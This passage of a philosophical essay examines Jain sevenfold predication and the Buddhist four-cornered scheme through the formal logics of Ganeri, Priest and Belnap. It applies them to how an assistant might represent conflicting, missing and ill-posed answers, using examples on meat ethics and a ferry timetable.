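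It seems better to add well-established findings to every standpoint before reasoning from any of them. If all the standpoints assert that fish feel pain, the utilitarian one does too, and the conclusion follows within it by ordinary logic. More generally, a claim that every standpoint asserts can serve as a premise in any of them, while a claim that only some assert can serve as a premise only in those.

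Ganeri thinks S5 was the wrong modal logic for the purpose. In S5, whatever is true is possible, which here would mean that every truth is asserted by someone, and there are surely truths that nobody asserts. He also rejects the principle that whatever is possibly possible is possible. A utilitarian might attribute to contractarians a view that no contractarian holds. In that case, one standpoint asserts that another asserts p, although no standpoint asserts p. He therefore prefers a weaker modal logic. Omori asks whether modal logics other than S5 would define the same D2.

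### Two standpoints, one pair of values, two results

Many-valued logics usually come with truth tables, which give the value of "A and B" once one knows the values of A and B. No such table can work exactly for a discussion. Take utilitarianism and strict contractarianism, leave out animal science, and let A be "eating farmed animals is wrong". A has the values t and f. Now consider two choices for B:

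| Choice of B | Utilitarianism on B | Contractarianism on B | Values of B | Values of "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying leather is wrong | asserts | denies | t, f | t, f |
| Nobody owes animals anything | denies | asserts | t, f | f |

A and B have the same values in both rows. In the first, utilitarianism asserts both A and B, and contractarianism denies the conjunction. In the second, utilitarianism denies B and contractarianism denies A, so both reject "eating farmed animals is wrong and nobody owes animals anything". The value of the conjunction depends on whether the same standpoint asserts both A and B, which can't be determined from their separate values.

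Ganeri repairs this with an idea from the logician Nicholas Rescher, who allowed a truth table to list several possible results in one cell. Rescher called such a system quasi-truth-functional. Ganeri works it out for standpoints that take a side on every proposition, which he calls optimal. With no neutral standpoints, a claim is either agreed true, agreed false or split, and the table for "and" is:

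| A and B | B agreed true | B agreed false | B split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A agreed true** | agreed true | agreed false | split |
| **A agreed false** | agreed false | agreed false | agreed false |
| **A split** | split | agreed false | split or agreed false |

Only the last cell is uncertain, and some useful inferences hold even there. If any standpoint denies A, that standpoint also denies "A and B", whatever B is. But if we know only that some standpoint asserts A and some standpoint asserts B, we can't infer anything about "A and B". Some standpoints might assert it, some might deny it, or both.

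Neutral standpoints make the uncertainty worse because it can then arise within a single standpoint. Animal science is neutral about "eating farmed animals is wrong" and about its negation, but it denies their conjunction, because it is consistent and denies every contradiction. It stays neutral about the conjunction of the first claim with itself. A standpoint that is neutral about two claims can therefore be neutral about their conjunction or deny it. Ganeri says only that a suitable table for the full seven-valued system is presumably possible.

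Rescher's method can turn a quasi-truth-functional system into an ordinary one by treating each set of possible results as a new value. Three old values give seven new ones, but Ganeri resists identifying these with the Jain seven. The match would work only if "inexpressible" meant that all the standpoints agree, and no Jain text supports that. The two sets of seven also serve different purposes. "Split or agreed false" means that the logician doesn't know which state the discussion is in, whereas "it is; it is not" describes an actual disagreement.

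Ganeri concludes that the lack of ordinary truth tables is not a fatal flaw. That seems right, but table cells with several results only show where information is missing. A program that has to determine whether anyone asserts "A and B" would do better to record what each standpoint contains and check the standpoints one at a time.

### Rescher's axioms for assertion

Axioms for that kind of checking already existed in Rescher's work on the logic of assertion, and Ganeri thinks the Jains would accept four of his principles:

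- **Nonvacuousness:** every standpoint asserts something.
- **Conjunction:** if a standpoint asserts p and asserts q, it asserts "p and q".
- **Consistency:** no standpoint asserts "p and not-p".
- **Commitment:** if q follows from p, a standpoint that asserts p also asserts q.

He then defines "*syāt* p" as "some standpoint asserts p" and adds a suitable modal logic. For the simpler system without neutrality, he adds an axiom of optimality, which rules out any standpoint that asserts neither p nor not-p.

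Under these axioms, explosion fails in the discussion but holds inside a standpoint. If a standpoint asserted both p and not-p, the conjunction principle would commit it to "p and not-p", and the commitment axiom would then commit it to every sentence. The consistency axiom rules out such a standpoint. Bharucha and Kamat's interpretation would have to drop the consistency axiom, and Matilal's would have to drop the conjunction principle.

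Rescher also considered the axiom that whatever everyone asserts is true. Ganeri sees no reason to think the Jains would accept it, and an assistant has good reason not to, because a mistake shared by every standpoint would count as true. But without the axiom, the system never licenses an unqualified assertion. Even if all three standpoints assert that farmed animals can suffer, it doesn't follow that they can. An assistant needs another reason to say so without qualification, which would normally be the evidence itself.

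The Jains held that each standpoint reveals part of reality and that one understands a thing fully by integrating them all, not just by listing who asserts what. Priest and Routley warned that a theory of this kind risks triviality unless it restricts whose partial truths it accepts. Ganeri's solution is to integrate reports of claims instead of the claims themselves. For example, a contractarian cannot accept that eating farmed animals is wrong without contradicting contractarianism, but people of every standpoint can accept that it is wrong from a utilitarian standpoint.

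If integrating all the standpoints is supposed to give a complete account of reality, then every truth must be asserted from at least one of them. Ganeri therefore has to restore to his modal logic the S5 principle he had rejected, at least for Jains who go this far. An assistant can report several views accurately without claiming that they add up to the whole truth, and it would be odd to claim this for three standpoints on farming.

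### Priest's plurivalent logic

Priest formalizes the sevenfold scheme in another way, using plurivalent logic, which lets a sentence have one or more values from a list, whereas an ordinary many-valued logic gives it exactly one. In *Buddhist and Jain Logic*, he uses three values for the Jain case: t (just true), f (just false) and i, whose meaning he leaves open at first. A sentence can have any non-empty set of these values, and there are again seven such sets. Peking University's *June 3rd Talks by Graham Priest* (2025) records his thesis that the sevenfold scheme prefigures a three-valued plurivalent logic.

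To find the values of "A and B", one takes every value of A with every value of B, and works out each pair by an ordinary three-valued table. The table ranks f lowest, i in the middle and t highest, and gives a conjunction the lower of its two values. Suppose A has the values {t, f} and B has {t, i}. The four pairs are:

| A and B | B is t | B is i |
|---|---|---|
| **A is t** | t | i |
| **A is f** | f | f |

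So "A and B" has the values {t, i, f}. Negation works on each value separately, swapping t and f and leaving i unchanged. If A has the values {t, i}, "not-A" has {f, i}.

An inference is valid if, whenever each premise has at least one acceptable value, the conclusion has one too. The value t is acceptable, and so is i if it means "both true and false". Explosion, the inference from A and "not-A" to any B, fails whether or not i is acceptable. If A has the values t and f, and B has only f, then "not-A" also has t and f, so both premises have an acceptable value and B does not.

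Unlike Ganeri's system, Priest's keeps adjunction. If A and B each have an acceptable value, combining those values gives an acceptable value for "A and B". Priest proves that, for the logics he considers, letting sentences have several values produces the same valid inferences as giving each sentence one value and adding "both" to the list of values. If i means "neither true nor false", the result is First Degree Entailment, the four-valued logic of Belnap and Dunn. If i means "both", the result is a three-valued logic that Priest calls LP, the Logic of Paradox.

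For contested questions this has an awkward result. Let A be "eating farmed animals is wrong", with t from utilitarianism and f from contractarianism. "Not-A" has f from utilitarianism and t from contractarianism. The pairs for "A and not-A" are:

| A and not-A | Not-A is f | Not-A is t |
|---|---|---|
| **A is t** | f | t |
| **A is f** | f | f |

The conjunction has the values {f, t}, so it counts as acceptable, although neither standpoint asserts it. The t in the top right comes from pairing utilitarianism's value for A with contractarianism's value for "not-A", a pair that no single standpoint contains.

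The same problem explains how Priest's tables differ from Rescher's. For a conjunction of two split claims, Rescher's table allows either split or agreed false, while the plurivalent rule always gives split. If each standpoint's values follow the three-valued table, the plurivalent rule includes every value that some standpoint gives, but it can also add values that none gives. It gives the right result for the leather example, but for "nobody owes animals anything" it adds a t that neither standpoint gives.

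A defender of the plurivalent logic could reply that the values describe the thing itself, not people's opinions about it. A pot exists in one respect and not in another, so it makes sense to call "it exists and it does not exist" true. That fits the Jain belief that things have many aspects. But this reply doesn't help with the meat example, where the values stand for rival answers and each side thinks the other is mistaken.

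Priest mentions a stricter test in an appendix, on which a sentence is acceptable only if all its values are. "Eating farmed animals is wrong" then fails, as do its negation and the conjunction of the two, so an assistant would not affirm a contradiction that neither standpoint accepts, as it would with the loose test. But the same mistake occurs with "or". If A has {t, f}, so does "not-A", and pairing the f of each makes "A or not-A" partly false. An assistant using the strict test would therefore not affirm "either eating farmed animals is wrong or it isn't", a triviality that both standpoints accept.

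### Priest's earlier version with facets

*Jaina Logic* (Priest 2008) formalises the Jain account with both many-valued and modal techniques. *Modal Formulas True at Some Point in Every Model* (Humberstone 2008) describes the modal version, whose models contain "facets" in place of possible worlds. Each facet gives a sentence one of three values, and a sentence is true in the model if it is true at some facet. A conclusion follows from a set of premises if it is true at some facet in every model where each premise is true at some facet.

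The modal version evaluates a conjunction at one facet at a time. Suppose utilitarianism and contractarianism are two facets, with A true at one and "not-A" true at the other. "A and not-A" is false at both, so it is not true in the model. Adjunction therefore fails, as in Jaśkowski's logic. A contradiction could still hold at a single facet if A has the value i there and i means "both", but disagreement between consistent facets cannot produce one. This makes the modal version a better guide than the plurivalent one for questions on which the parties disagree.

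Humberstone studies a simpler analogue with two values at each point and finds that the restriction is severe. Two sentences can each be true at some point in every model when their conjunction is not. The inference from "A" and "if A then B" to "B" also fails. But if a *single* sentence is true at some point, whatever follows from it classically is true at that same point.

Priest's facets are closer to Jaśkowski's participants than to Ganeri's standpoints. A facet assigns a value to every sentence by a fixed table, whereas one of Ganeri's standpoints can include "A or not-A" without including either half. In *Jaśkowski and the Jains* (2024), Priest credits the Jains with an idea similar to Jaśkowski's about two thousand years before him, though they lacked his logical tools. He adds that Jain thought suggests a new family of discussive logics with more than two values.

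### What an assistant could infer

None of these philosophers proposes that an assistant should use his system, so the applications here are extrapolations. The natural design would be a separate store of claims, each with its values or its standpoints, which a language model could consult before it wrote a reply. The two main versions would then allow different inferences:

| Information in the store | Possible conclusion | Ganeri's version | Plurivalent version |
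|---|---|---|---|
| Every standpoint asserts A; one asserts B | A and B | Yes | Yes |
| One standpoint asserts A; another asserts B | A and B | Only if one standpoint asserts both | Yes |
| One standpoint asserts A; another asserts not-A | A and not-A | No | Yes |
| One standpoint asserts A; another asserts not-A | Any sentence at all | No | No |
| Some standpoint asserts "A or B"; some standpoint asserts not-A | B | Only if one standpoint asserts both premises | No |

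The plurivalent version suits sources that report on different things. It would let the jury combine the white van with the number plate ending in 7, or let a weather system combine reports from many stations. It works less well when sources answer the same question differently, as they do on contested questions. An assistant using it could write "eating farmed animals is wrong and it isn't wrong". Users would struggle to make sense of that, and would reasonably ask who holds each view.

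In Ganeri's version, that question always has an answer. Clerbout and Gorisse, in Uckelman's collection, turn the same requirement into a debating game in which the seven Jain standpoints are seven contexts. If a speaker asserts "*syāt* A" and is challenged, she must choose one of the contexts and defend A there. She can reasonably assert "*syāt*, eating farmed animals is wrong" if the game includes a utilitarian context, since she can choose that one. But she can't reasonably assert "*syāt*, it is wrong and it isn't", because there is no context in which she could defend it.

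The game gives an assistant a simple rule, which is to call a claim arguable only if it can name a standpoint that supports it. Under this rule, an assistant could not use the phrase "Some would argue that...", which is common in surveys of opinion, unless it could identify who would argue it. Clerbout and Gorisse admit that their game is unfinished. A standard formal language assumes that words mean the same thing in every context, but Jain standpoints can differ about what counts as a pot, and a utilitarian and a contractarian may differ about what "wrong" means.

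Ganeri's version also preserves reasoning by elimination, which most paraconsistent logics with a value "both" have to give up. If, on the utilitarian view, the cheapest acceptable protein is either beef or beans, and beef isn't acceptable, an assistant can conclude that on this view it is beans, even if beef is acceptable from another standpoint. In the plurivalent version, "beef is acceptable" would have the values t and f, which would make the inference invalid even for a user who had asked only about utilitarianism.

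### The court recorder

Ganeri's comparison of the Jain logician to a court recorder holds for the feature he emphasises. A point that every witness accepts has the value t alone, while a point that only some accept has t together with f or u. A lawyer could tell from the values where the witnesses agree, but she would have to check which values are missing, because the presence of t means only that at least one witness accepts the point.

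A court record also gives names, reasons and exact words, which the seven states leave out. One credible witness against ten doubtful ones produces the same state as ten credible witnesses against one doubtful one. The states are more like an index to the record, useful for finding the disputed points quickly. An assistant that told users only "this is disputed" would leave out the testimony they need to judge the question.

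Ganeri's consistency axiom also excludes any standpoint that contradicts itself. Many people hold inconsistent views about animals, such as that it is wrong to make them suffer for pleasure but fine to eat them for the taste. To represent such a person, an assistant would have to split her views into two standpoints or revise them into one consistent standpoint. Either way, it would record something she did not say and lose the contradiction, which may be the most important thing to record.

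The commitment principle has the opposite effect and credits a standpoint with claims its holders never made. Suppose strict contractarianism says that moral duties exist only between beings who can make agreements. Babies cannot make agreements, so nobody owes babies anything, and the axioms add this claim to the standpoint. Most people drawn to the view would sooner revise it than accept that. Philosophers use arguments of this kind to criticise a theory. An assistant can reasonably tell a user that the conclusion seems to follow from the contractarian's premise, but it should present this as an objection that contractarians have to answer, not as something they believe.

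## Both, neither, or none of the four: the Buddhist scheme

Each of the seven Jain forms asserts something about its subject, but in the best-known use of the Buddhist four-cornered scheme (*catuṣkoṭi*), the Buddha rejects all four options: true, false, both and neither. First Degree Entailment (FDE), the logic of Belnap and Dunn, has a value for each option but none for rejecting them all, and philosophers disagree about whether it needs one.

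### The dialogue with Vacchagotta

In the early Buddhist dialogue *To Vacchagotta on Fire*, a wanderer named Vacchagotta asks the Buddha whether he holds any of ten positions, and the Buddha says he holds none of them. Six form three pairs: the cosmos is eternal or not, it is finite or infinite, and the soul is the same as the body or different from it. The other four concern what happens after death to a Tathāgata, a fully awakened person such as the Buddha: he exists, he does not exist, he both exists and does not exist, or he neither exists nor does not exist.

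Vacchagotta adds "only this is true, anything otherwise is worthless" to every position, so the Buddha might be rejecting only that addition, much as a Jain would object to *eva* without *syāt*. But Vacchagotta then asks, without the addition, where a monk whose mind is released reappears after death. The Buddha answers that "reappears" doesn't apply. He gives the same answer to "does not reappear", to both and to neither, and Vacchagotta admits that he is confused.

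The Buddha asks Vacchagotta what he would say if a fire went out and someone asked whether it had gone east, west, north or south. Vacchagotta replies that the question doesn't apply, because the fire depended on grass and timber and went out when it had consumed them. The Buddha says the same is true of the Tathāgata, who has given up everything by which anyone could describe him.

Other dialogues give other reasons for refusing to answer. *The Logic of the Catuskoti* (Priest, 2010) quotes one in which the Buddha describes a man shot with a poisoned arrow. The man won't let the surgeon remove it until he knows the archer's name, clan, height and home village, and he dies without finding out. On this account, the questions might well have answers, but looking for them doesn't help anyone towards awakening. *With Vacchagotta* gives a reason closer to the one in the fire example. The Buddha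 doesn't answer because he doesn't take the body, feelings, perceptions or consciousness to be a self, and the question seems to assume a self.

Anālayo, in *The Function of Silence in Āgama Literature*, finds that the function of silence in the early texts varies with context, so a single explanation probably doesn't cover all the refusals. In the arrow simile, the reason for not answering depends on what the questioner needs, while in the fire simile it depends on what the question assumes. The Buddha could use the first reason because he knew why his monks had come to him. An assistant would need similar information about its user, and often it has only the question.

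### Keeping the four options apart

Siderits (2019), in *The Fifth Corner of Four*, a review of Priest's 2018 book of that name, compares the scheme to a dilemma with two extra options. It is supposed to list every stance one could take on whether a thing has some property. The obvious way to write it in symbols is:

1. A
2. not-A
3. A and not-A
4. not-(A or not-A)

In classical logic these are not four separate options. The third, "A and not-A", implies both the first and the second. The fourth is equivalent to "not-A and not-not-A", which is the same as the third because not-not-A is equivalent to A. Both are contradictions, so neither can be true, and it is hard to see why anyone would have listed them.

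Priest solves this by treating truth and falsity as two questions with independent answers. A is false if its negation is true, but A can fail to be true without being false. There are then four combinations:

| | A is false | A is not false |
|---|---|---|
| **A is true** | both | true only |
| **A is not true** | false only | neither |

The four options don't overlap and together they cover every case, so Priest compares the early scheme to a law of the excluded fifth. He and the philosopher Jay Garfield pointed out in 2009 that the options match the four values of FDE.

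Some Buddhist uses of the scheme don't fit this table. Westerhoff (2019), in *Review of Graham Priest*, discusses a common argument about whether things are caused by themselves, by other things, by both or by neither. There "both" means partly by themselves and partly by other things, which is not a contradiction. Similarly, if a parent asks whether a child's height comes from her genes or her diet and the doctor says "both", the doctor is not contradicting himself or herself. An assistant that stored this answer as "true and false" would wrongly represent the question as disputed.

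### The rules of First Degree Entailment

FDE gives each sentence exactly one of four values: t (true only), f (false only), b (both) or n (neither). Priest states the rules for compound sentences as separate conditions for truth and for falsity:

- "Not-A" is true if A is false, and false if A is true.
- "A and B" is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false.
- "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, and false if both parts are false.

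Negation therefore swaps t and f and leaves b and n as they are. The rule for "and" gives this table:

| A and B | B is t | B is b | B is n | B is f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A is t** | t | b | n | f |
| **A is b** | b | b | f | f |
| **A is n** | n | f | n | f |
| **A is f** | f | f | f | f |

Logicians usually draw the values as a diamond, with t at the top, f at the bottom, and b and n at the sides. Neither b nor n is above the other. A conjunction gets the highest value that is equal to or below the values of both parts, and a disjunction gets the lowest value that is equal to or above both parts' values.

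The cell for b and n surprises people. Suppose A is both true and false, and B is neither. Then "A and B" is not true, because B is not true, and it is false, because A is false. Its value is therefore f (false only). One of Priest's slides gives n here, which must be a mistake, since the conditions on the same slide and the diamond both give f. Similarly, "A or B" is true because A is true, and not false because B is not false, so its value is t.

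An inference is valid in FDE if the conclusion has the value t or b whenever every premise does. This blocks explosion. If A is b and B is f, then "not-A" is also b, so the premises A and "not-A" are both acceptable but the conclusion B is not. Adjunction remains valid, so "A and not-A" has the value b and is acceptable, as it is in plurivalent logic.

The law of excluded middle fails in FDE because if A has the value n, so does "A or not-A". If every simple sentence has the value n, so does every compound built from them. No sentence is therefore acceptable under every assignment of values, which means that FDE has no logical truths, though it does have valid inferences. An assistant that followed FDE strictly could not even affirm that Europa's ocean either has life in it or doesn't.

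### What a computer's sources have told it

Belnap read the four values as a record of what a computer's sources have told it about a claim. With t, they have told it only that the claim is true; with f, only that it is false; with b, they have told it both; and with n, they have told it nothing. Suppose a tourist office has a small database about a ferry, with reports from the captain and the harbourmaster:

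| Claim | Captain | Harbourmaster | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry takes bicycles | true | true | t |
| The ferry takes lorries | false | – | f |
| The ferry runs on Sundays | true | false | b |
| The café on board opens in winter | – | – | n |

A simpler database might mark the last two claims "unknown", which would hide a difference that matters to the office. A clerk could settle the question about Sundays by asking the captain and the harbourmaster which of them has the old timetable, but for the café she would have to find somebody who knows.

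On Belnap's reading, b means that one of the two men is wrong about whether the ferry runs on Sundays, and the computer can't tell which. Priest allows the stronger, dialetheist reading, on which a statement can be both true and false. He thinks the wording of the Buddhist texts suggests it, but an assistant needs only Belnap's reading.

Belnap's reading also explains the odd cell in the table. The harbourmaster's report counts against "the ferry runs on Sundays and the café opens in winter", and no report supports it, since nobody has mentioned the café. The value f is therefore correct if it means "there is evidence against this and none for it". But a tourist who saw the word "false" would conclude too much, because the captain may be right and the café may be open. The tourist would make the opposite mistake with "the ferry runs on Sundays or the café opens in winter", which has the value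 t although the only evidence for it is the captain's disputed word.

Reporting the value FDE calculates for a compound claim can look like taking sides on a contested question. Suppose "eating farmed animals is wrong" has the value b, because a utilitarian source supports it and a contractarian source rejects it, and the database has nothing on whether cultured meat would be better for the climate. FDE gives f to "eating farmed animals is wrong and cultured meat would be better for the climate", which seems to favour the contractarian. If "and" becomes "or", it gives t, which seems to favour the utilitarian. In Ganeri's system the conjunction would have the value u as well as f, because utilitarianism is neutral about it, and the u would show readers that the matter was still open. With FDE, it is safer to report on each part of a compound claim separately and not show users the calculated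 value.

A larger difficulty comes from the way reports accumulate. Besides the diamond, the four values have an order by amount of information, with n at the bottom, t and f in the middle, and b at the top. A new report can raise a claim in this order but never lower it. Even if ten passengers confirm that they took the ferry on a Sunday, the value stays at b. Similarly, one crank's report could move "human activity causes climate change" from t to b, and no amount of further evidence would move it back. An assistant that treated b as "contested" would constantly create false balance. Someone has to weigh the sources before applying FDE, which has no rules for doing so.

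Belnap's reading also assumes that each source calls a claim true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices* points out that this works for a single computer but not for a network. If one computer passes on "true only" and another passes on "both", the server that receives these reports has a combination that isn't among the original four values. Reducing it to b would lose information. The server needs sixteen values, one for each set of the original four, and a computer that took reports from such servers would need 65,536.

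An assistant is in roughly the server's position. It should not count a travel website that mentions a disagreement about the Sunday ferry as a third party to that disagreement. An encyclopedia article that surveys views on eating meat differs in the same way from an essay that defends one of them. Adding values would preserve this distinction between reporting a disagreement and taking part in it, but would not change which conclusions follow from which premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logic is still FDE however many times one repeats the step, as long as one keeps to a single set of connectives. The extra values are useful for recording where a claim came from, and an assistant could record that in plain words.

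### Refusing all four

Nāgārjuna, a Buddhist monk whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places between 150 and 250 CE, used the scheme more than anyone. He founded the Madhyamaka school, which teaches that nothing exists independently, by its own nature. In his main work he repeatedly lists the four options for a subject and refuses them all. For example, he writes that one does not say that the Buddha exists after nirvana, that he doesn't exist, that he does both, or that he does neither.

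Priest shows how to represent this with a fifth value, e, for "none of the above". It is not an acceptable value, and any compound with a part that is e is itself e. If A is t and B is n, then "A or B" is t, but if A is t and B is e, then "A or B" is e. So "A or B" no longer follows from A, although it does in FDE.

After building this logic, Priest argues in the same paper that Nāgārjuna probably didn't need it. Candrakīrti and Tsongkhapa, two of the most respected Madhyamaka commentators, deny that there is a fifth possibility, and Nāgārjuna's arguments would fail if there were one. For example, he assumes that nirvana exists by its own nature, shows that each of the four options is then impossible, and concludes that the assumption is wrong. If there were a fifth option, he would have missed a case here and in chapter after chapter. On this interpretation, he rules out the four options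 only under an assumption that he goes on to reject.

In his 2018 book, Priest nevertheless uses the fifth value, which now means "ineffable", or impossible to put into words. Kapsner (2020), in *Cutting Corners*, notes that a statement can't be ineffable, since somebody has stated it. Priest therefore attaches the five values to states of affairs, which may obtain (be the case), fail to obtain, do both, do neither, or be ineffable. Kapsner raises four objections to this approach.

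Kapsner argues that the fifth value, e, is a different kind of thing from the other four, because whether a state of affairs obtains has little to do with whether anyone can describe it. He also asks why ineffability should be a logical value when nobody would add one for "clumsily phrased". In the final version of Priest's system, a state of affairs can be ineffable and also obtain. If every ineffable state also has one of the other four values, the fifth makes no difference to which inferences are valid, and Kapsner finds no Buddhist text in which a state has to be ineffable and nothing else. The objection he considers most serious concerns Priest's decision to leave e out of the acceptable values because ineffability isn't a kind of truth. Kapsner argues that the test for states of affairs should be whether they obtain, and some ineffable states may obtain while others don't.

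He proposes keeping four values and treating the Buddha's refusals as comments on Vacchagotta's words. The Buddha declines every option because the words don't fit what Vacchagotta is trying to ask about, and he offers no better words because there are none.

Westerhoff defends a related explanation, that the question has a false presupposition. The number 5, for example, isn't red, but calling it "not red" is misleading too if that suggests it has some other colour. "Both" fails because 5 isn't red, and "neither" also fails if it suggests that 5 has a colour. Indian grammarians distinguished a negation that keeps the presupposition ("it is a non-red thing") from one that doesn't ("it is not the case that it is red"). Priest objected in 2010 that nothing in the texts shows the scheme using two negations. Westerhoff replies that the commentators Bhavya and Candrakīrti use this distinction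 to explain Nāgārjuna.

Priest's other objection is that false presuppositions don't require a refusal of all four options. If claims about things that don't exist are false, the second option covers them, and if they are neither true nor false, the fourth does. This reply works if n means "neither true nor false", but not for Belnap's n, which means that no source has reported anything. Suppose a tourist asks whether the midnight ferry is usually late, when there is no midnight ferry. The database has no reports about its punctuality, so the value is n, the same as for the café, but no amount of phoning would get the clerk an answer. Whether the scheme needs a fifth value therefore depends on what the first four mean, and a database of reports does need a separate mark for questions that rest on a mistake.

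This use of a fifth value also avoids most of Kapsner's objections. A sentence about the midnight ferry can be said, so nobody has to switch from statements to states of affairs. It is clearly not acceptable, because there is no such ferry. The spreading has a precedent in an older three-valued logic Kapsner mentions, which treats its middle value as "meaningless" and lets it spread in the same way. The rule would be too strict in conversation, though. If the tourist asked whether the ferry takes bicycles and whether the midnight one is late, the clerk could answer the first half.

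### Does FDE fit Nāgārjuna's arguments?

The philosopher Aaron Cotnoir objected in 2015 that Nāgārjuna regularly uses inferences that are invalid in FDE. Kreutz (2019), in *Recapture, Transparency, Negation and a Logic for the Catuskoti*, gives an example. Nāgārjuna argues that where there is change there is motion, and there is change in what is moving, so there is motion in it. This argument has the form "if A then B; A; so B". FDE has no conditional of its own, so one usually defines "if A then B" as "not-A or B". The argument is then a case of elimination, which fails in FDE, as in many paraconsistent logics, when A is b and B is f.

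Cotnoir proposed a replacement based on the Madhyamaka distinction between conventional truth, which is good enough for everyday life, and ultimate truth. Tsongkhapa had used this distinction to interpret a verse in which Nāgārjuna seems to accept all four options: that everything is real, not real, both, and neither. Tsongkhapa added "conventionally" or "ultimately" to each part, so that everything is real conventionally but not real ultimately. In Cotnoir's system, each claim is either conventionally true or not, and either ultimately false or not. This gives four possible combinations, and the logic is entirely classical.

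The method resembles the Jain treatment of the pot and has a similar drawback. The scholar Tom Tillemans, whom Priest quotes, complained that Tsongkhapa has to add words almost everywhere in the texts. Kreutz argues that Cotnoir's four options collapse as well. In classical logic a claim is false exactly when it is not true, so "true and false" and "neither true nor false" both become "true and not true". Cotnoir can fairly answer that his pairs combine truth in one sense with falsity in another, and that neither determines the other. Kreutz considers an answer of this kind but doubts that it suits Buddhists who held that language can express only conventional truth. He also objects that Cotnoir's system has no way to reject all four options, as Nāgārjuna usually does, and this objection is harder to answer.

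Kreutz also offers two defences of FDE. The first is that the scheme may be a view about how things can be rather than a theory of inference, and Priest told Kreutz that he sees it this way. Aristotle similarly kept the law of non-contradiction separate from his account of valid arguments. The second defence comes from Priest's earlier work, which recommends reasoning classically until a contradiction turns up. Kreutz adds that for Nāgārjuna change and motion are both contradictory notions, so A and B both have the value b and the conclusion about motion is acceptable. This helps very little, because an argument that works only when its conclusion is already acceptable gives nobody a reason to accept that conclusion.

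The default rule is more useful for assistants. An assistant could use elimination freely on undisputed facts and check for a conflict before relying on a disputed premise. But the rule assumes that conflicts are rare, and they are common on contested questions.

Westerhoff also worries, more generally, that no text could count against Priest's interpretation. When a Madhyamaka author rejects a claim because it is contradictory, Priest can answer that the author rejects only that contradiction, or that only the author's opponent objects to contradictions. Westerhoff compares this to defending the theory that all swans are black by refusing to call any white bird a swan. He also cites the Buddhist philosopher Kamalaśīla, who wrote that when two things exclude each other, denying one means affirming the other. This principle is close to the law of excluded middle, which FDE gives up.

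Green (2025), in *Reinterpreting Catuṣkoṭi in Contemporary Philosophy*, finds tension between non-classical logic and the religious purpose of the scheme, which was to loosen people's attachment to concepts. It is doubtful that FDE captures what Nāgārjuna meant, but it is a good logic for databases, and an assistant can use it that way whatever historians decide about his meaning.

### Rahlwes on the Jain "inexpressible"

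The questions the Buddha declined to answer may also explain the most obscure part of the Jain scheme, the term "inexpressible". Ganeri takes it to mean that some standpoint is neutral, while Priest leaves open whether it means "both" or "neither". Rahlwes argued in 2023 that Ganeri and Priest are both wrong about the later Jain authors Vādidevasūri and Yaśovijaya, and that the term is better compared to the Buddha's unanswered questions.

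Rahlwes reads the first forms as claims about qualities. Every real thing has some quality and lacks some other, which is consistent, as Balcerowicz said. "Inexpressible" then marks a case where it is a mistake either to affirm a quality or to deny it. Rahlwes's example is the category mistake of calling the general theory of relativity blue or non-blue. The vocabulary is also similar. When Nāgārjuna writes that one should not assert "empty" or "non-empty", he uses the Sanskrit phrase *na vaktavya*, which is very close to the Jain term *avaktavya*.

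Two further points count against Ganeri in particular. The Jain logician Prabhācandra described one sevenfold scheme for the seven standpoints and another for the four parameters, such as place and time. Rahlwes notes that only the second is the theory of qualified speech. Ganeri's system defines the seven forms by standpoints, so it seems to conflate the two. Ganeri also relied on a sentence by Prabhācandra, which he translated as saying that the fourth value involves no grasp of "truth or falsity". Balcerowicz translates the same words as "existence and non-existence", which would make the sentence about objects such as pots rather than truth values.

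Like Schang's reading, though, Rahlwes's is hard to apply to pots, since asking whether a pot exists is not ill-posed. Yaśovijaya himself explained that the word would have to convey an affirmative and a negative meaning at once, and that no such quality exists to be named. That sounds more like a shortage of words than an ill-posed question. We can safely conclude that "inexpressible" has at least three defensible readings, so it would be a poor label for an assistant to show users.

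### Three reasons not to say yes or no

None of these authors was designing an assistant, but their distinctions give one three different reasons for not answering a question with yes or no. The tourist office has an example of each:

| Reason | Question | A useful reply | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence conflicts | Does the ferry run on Sundays? | The captain says it does, but the harbourmaster says it doesn't. | Finding out which of them is mistaken |
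| The evidence is missing | Does the café open in winter? | I found nothing about its winter hours. | Asking someone who works there |
| The question is ill-posed | Is the midnight ferry usually late? | There is no midnight ferry. The last one leaves at nine. | Nothing, but the tourist can ask about another ferry |

An assistant could truthfully reply "I can't say" to all three, but the tourist still wouldn't know what to do next.

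The distinctions are harder to apply outside the harbour example. "Missing" can mean that the assistant found nothing or that nobody knows. Nobody knows whether there is life on Europa, and a user who thought the assistant had just found nothing might waste time searching. "Conflicting" covers the dispute between the two witnesses at the trial and the one between the utilitarian and the contractarian, but a recording from the warehouse would settle only the first. Both disputes get the value b, so an assistant has to add what kind of conflict it is.

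Some questions belong in different rows for different people. Some physicists say that the question of what happened before the Big Bang is ill-posed because time began then, while others have theories about an earlier universe. An assistant that called the question ill-posed would be siding with the first group. The Buddha took a side too, because his answer about the Tathāgata depends on there being no self to go anywhere after death, and many of his contemporaries believed there was one. But he did use the example of the fire to show Vacchagotta what was wrong with the question. An assistant that refuses a question as ill-posed should likewise name the assumption it rejects, so that the user can defend it.

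## Whether naming the standpoint removes the disagreement

Suppose a user asks whether eating farmed animals is wrong, and an assistant replies that it is wrong according to utilitarianism and not wrong according to strict contractarianism. Both parts of the reply are true, but a utilitarian and a contractarian could accept both and still disagree about whether eating farmed animals is wrong. The reply therefore seems to leave out what they disagree about.

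The objection can be set out in steps, with A standing for "eating farmed animals is wrong":

1. The user asked whether A.
2. An answer to that question has to be incompatible with A or with not-A.
3. The reply says only that A holds according to one view and not-A according to another.
4. This is compatible with A, since the contractarians may be mistaken, and with not-A, since the utilitarians may be.
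5. So the reply does not answer the question.

The reply could still help a user who already thinks that only suffering and happiness matter, because she can take the first half and conclude that eating farmed animals is wrong. A user who hasn't decided learns what she would have to accept. But she still has to choose whether to eat the chicken tonight, and she can't both eat it and leave it. Dharmakīrti makes a similar point with his joke about the camel, since a person told to eat yoghurt needs to know whether to run towards the yoghurt or the camel.

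### When the index completes the question

Step 2 is the weakest. If someone asks whether it is rude to keep one's shoes on indoors, "in a Japanese home yes, in many American homes no" is a good answer because it supplies the place that the question left out. The pot that exists in Pāṭaliputra but not in Kānyakubja is the same kind of case.

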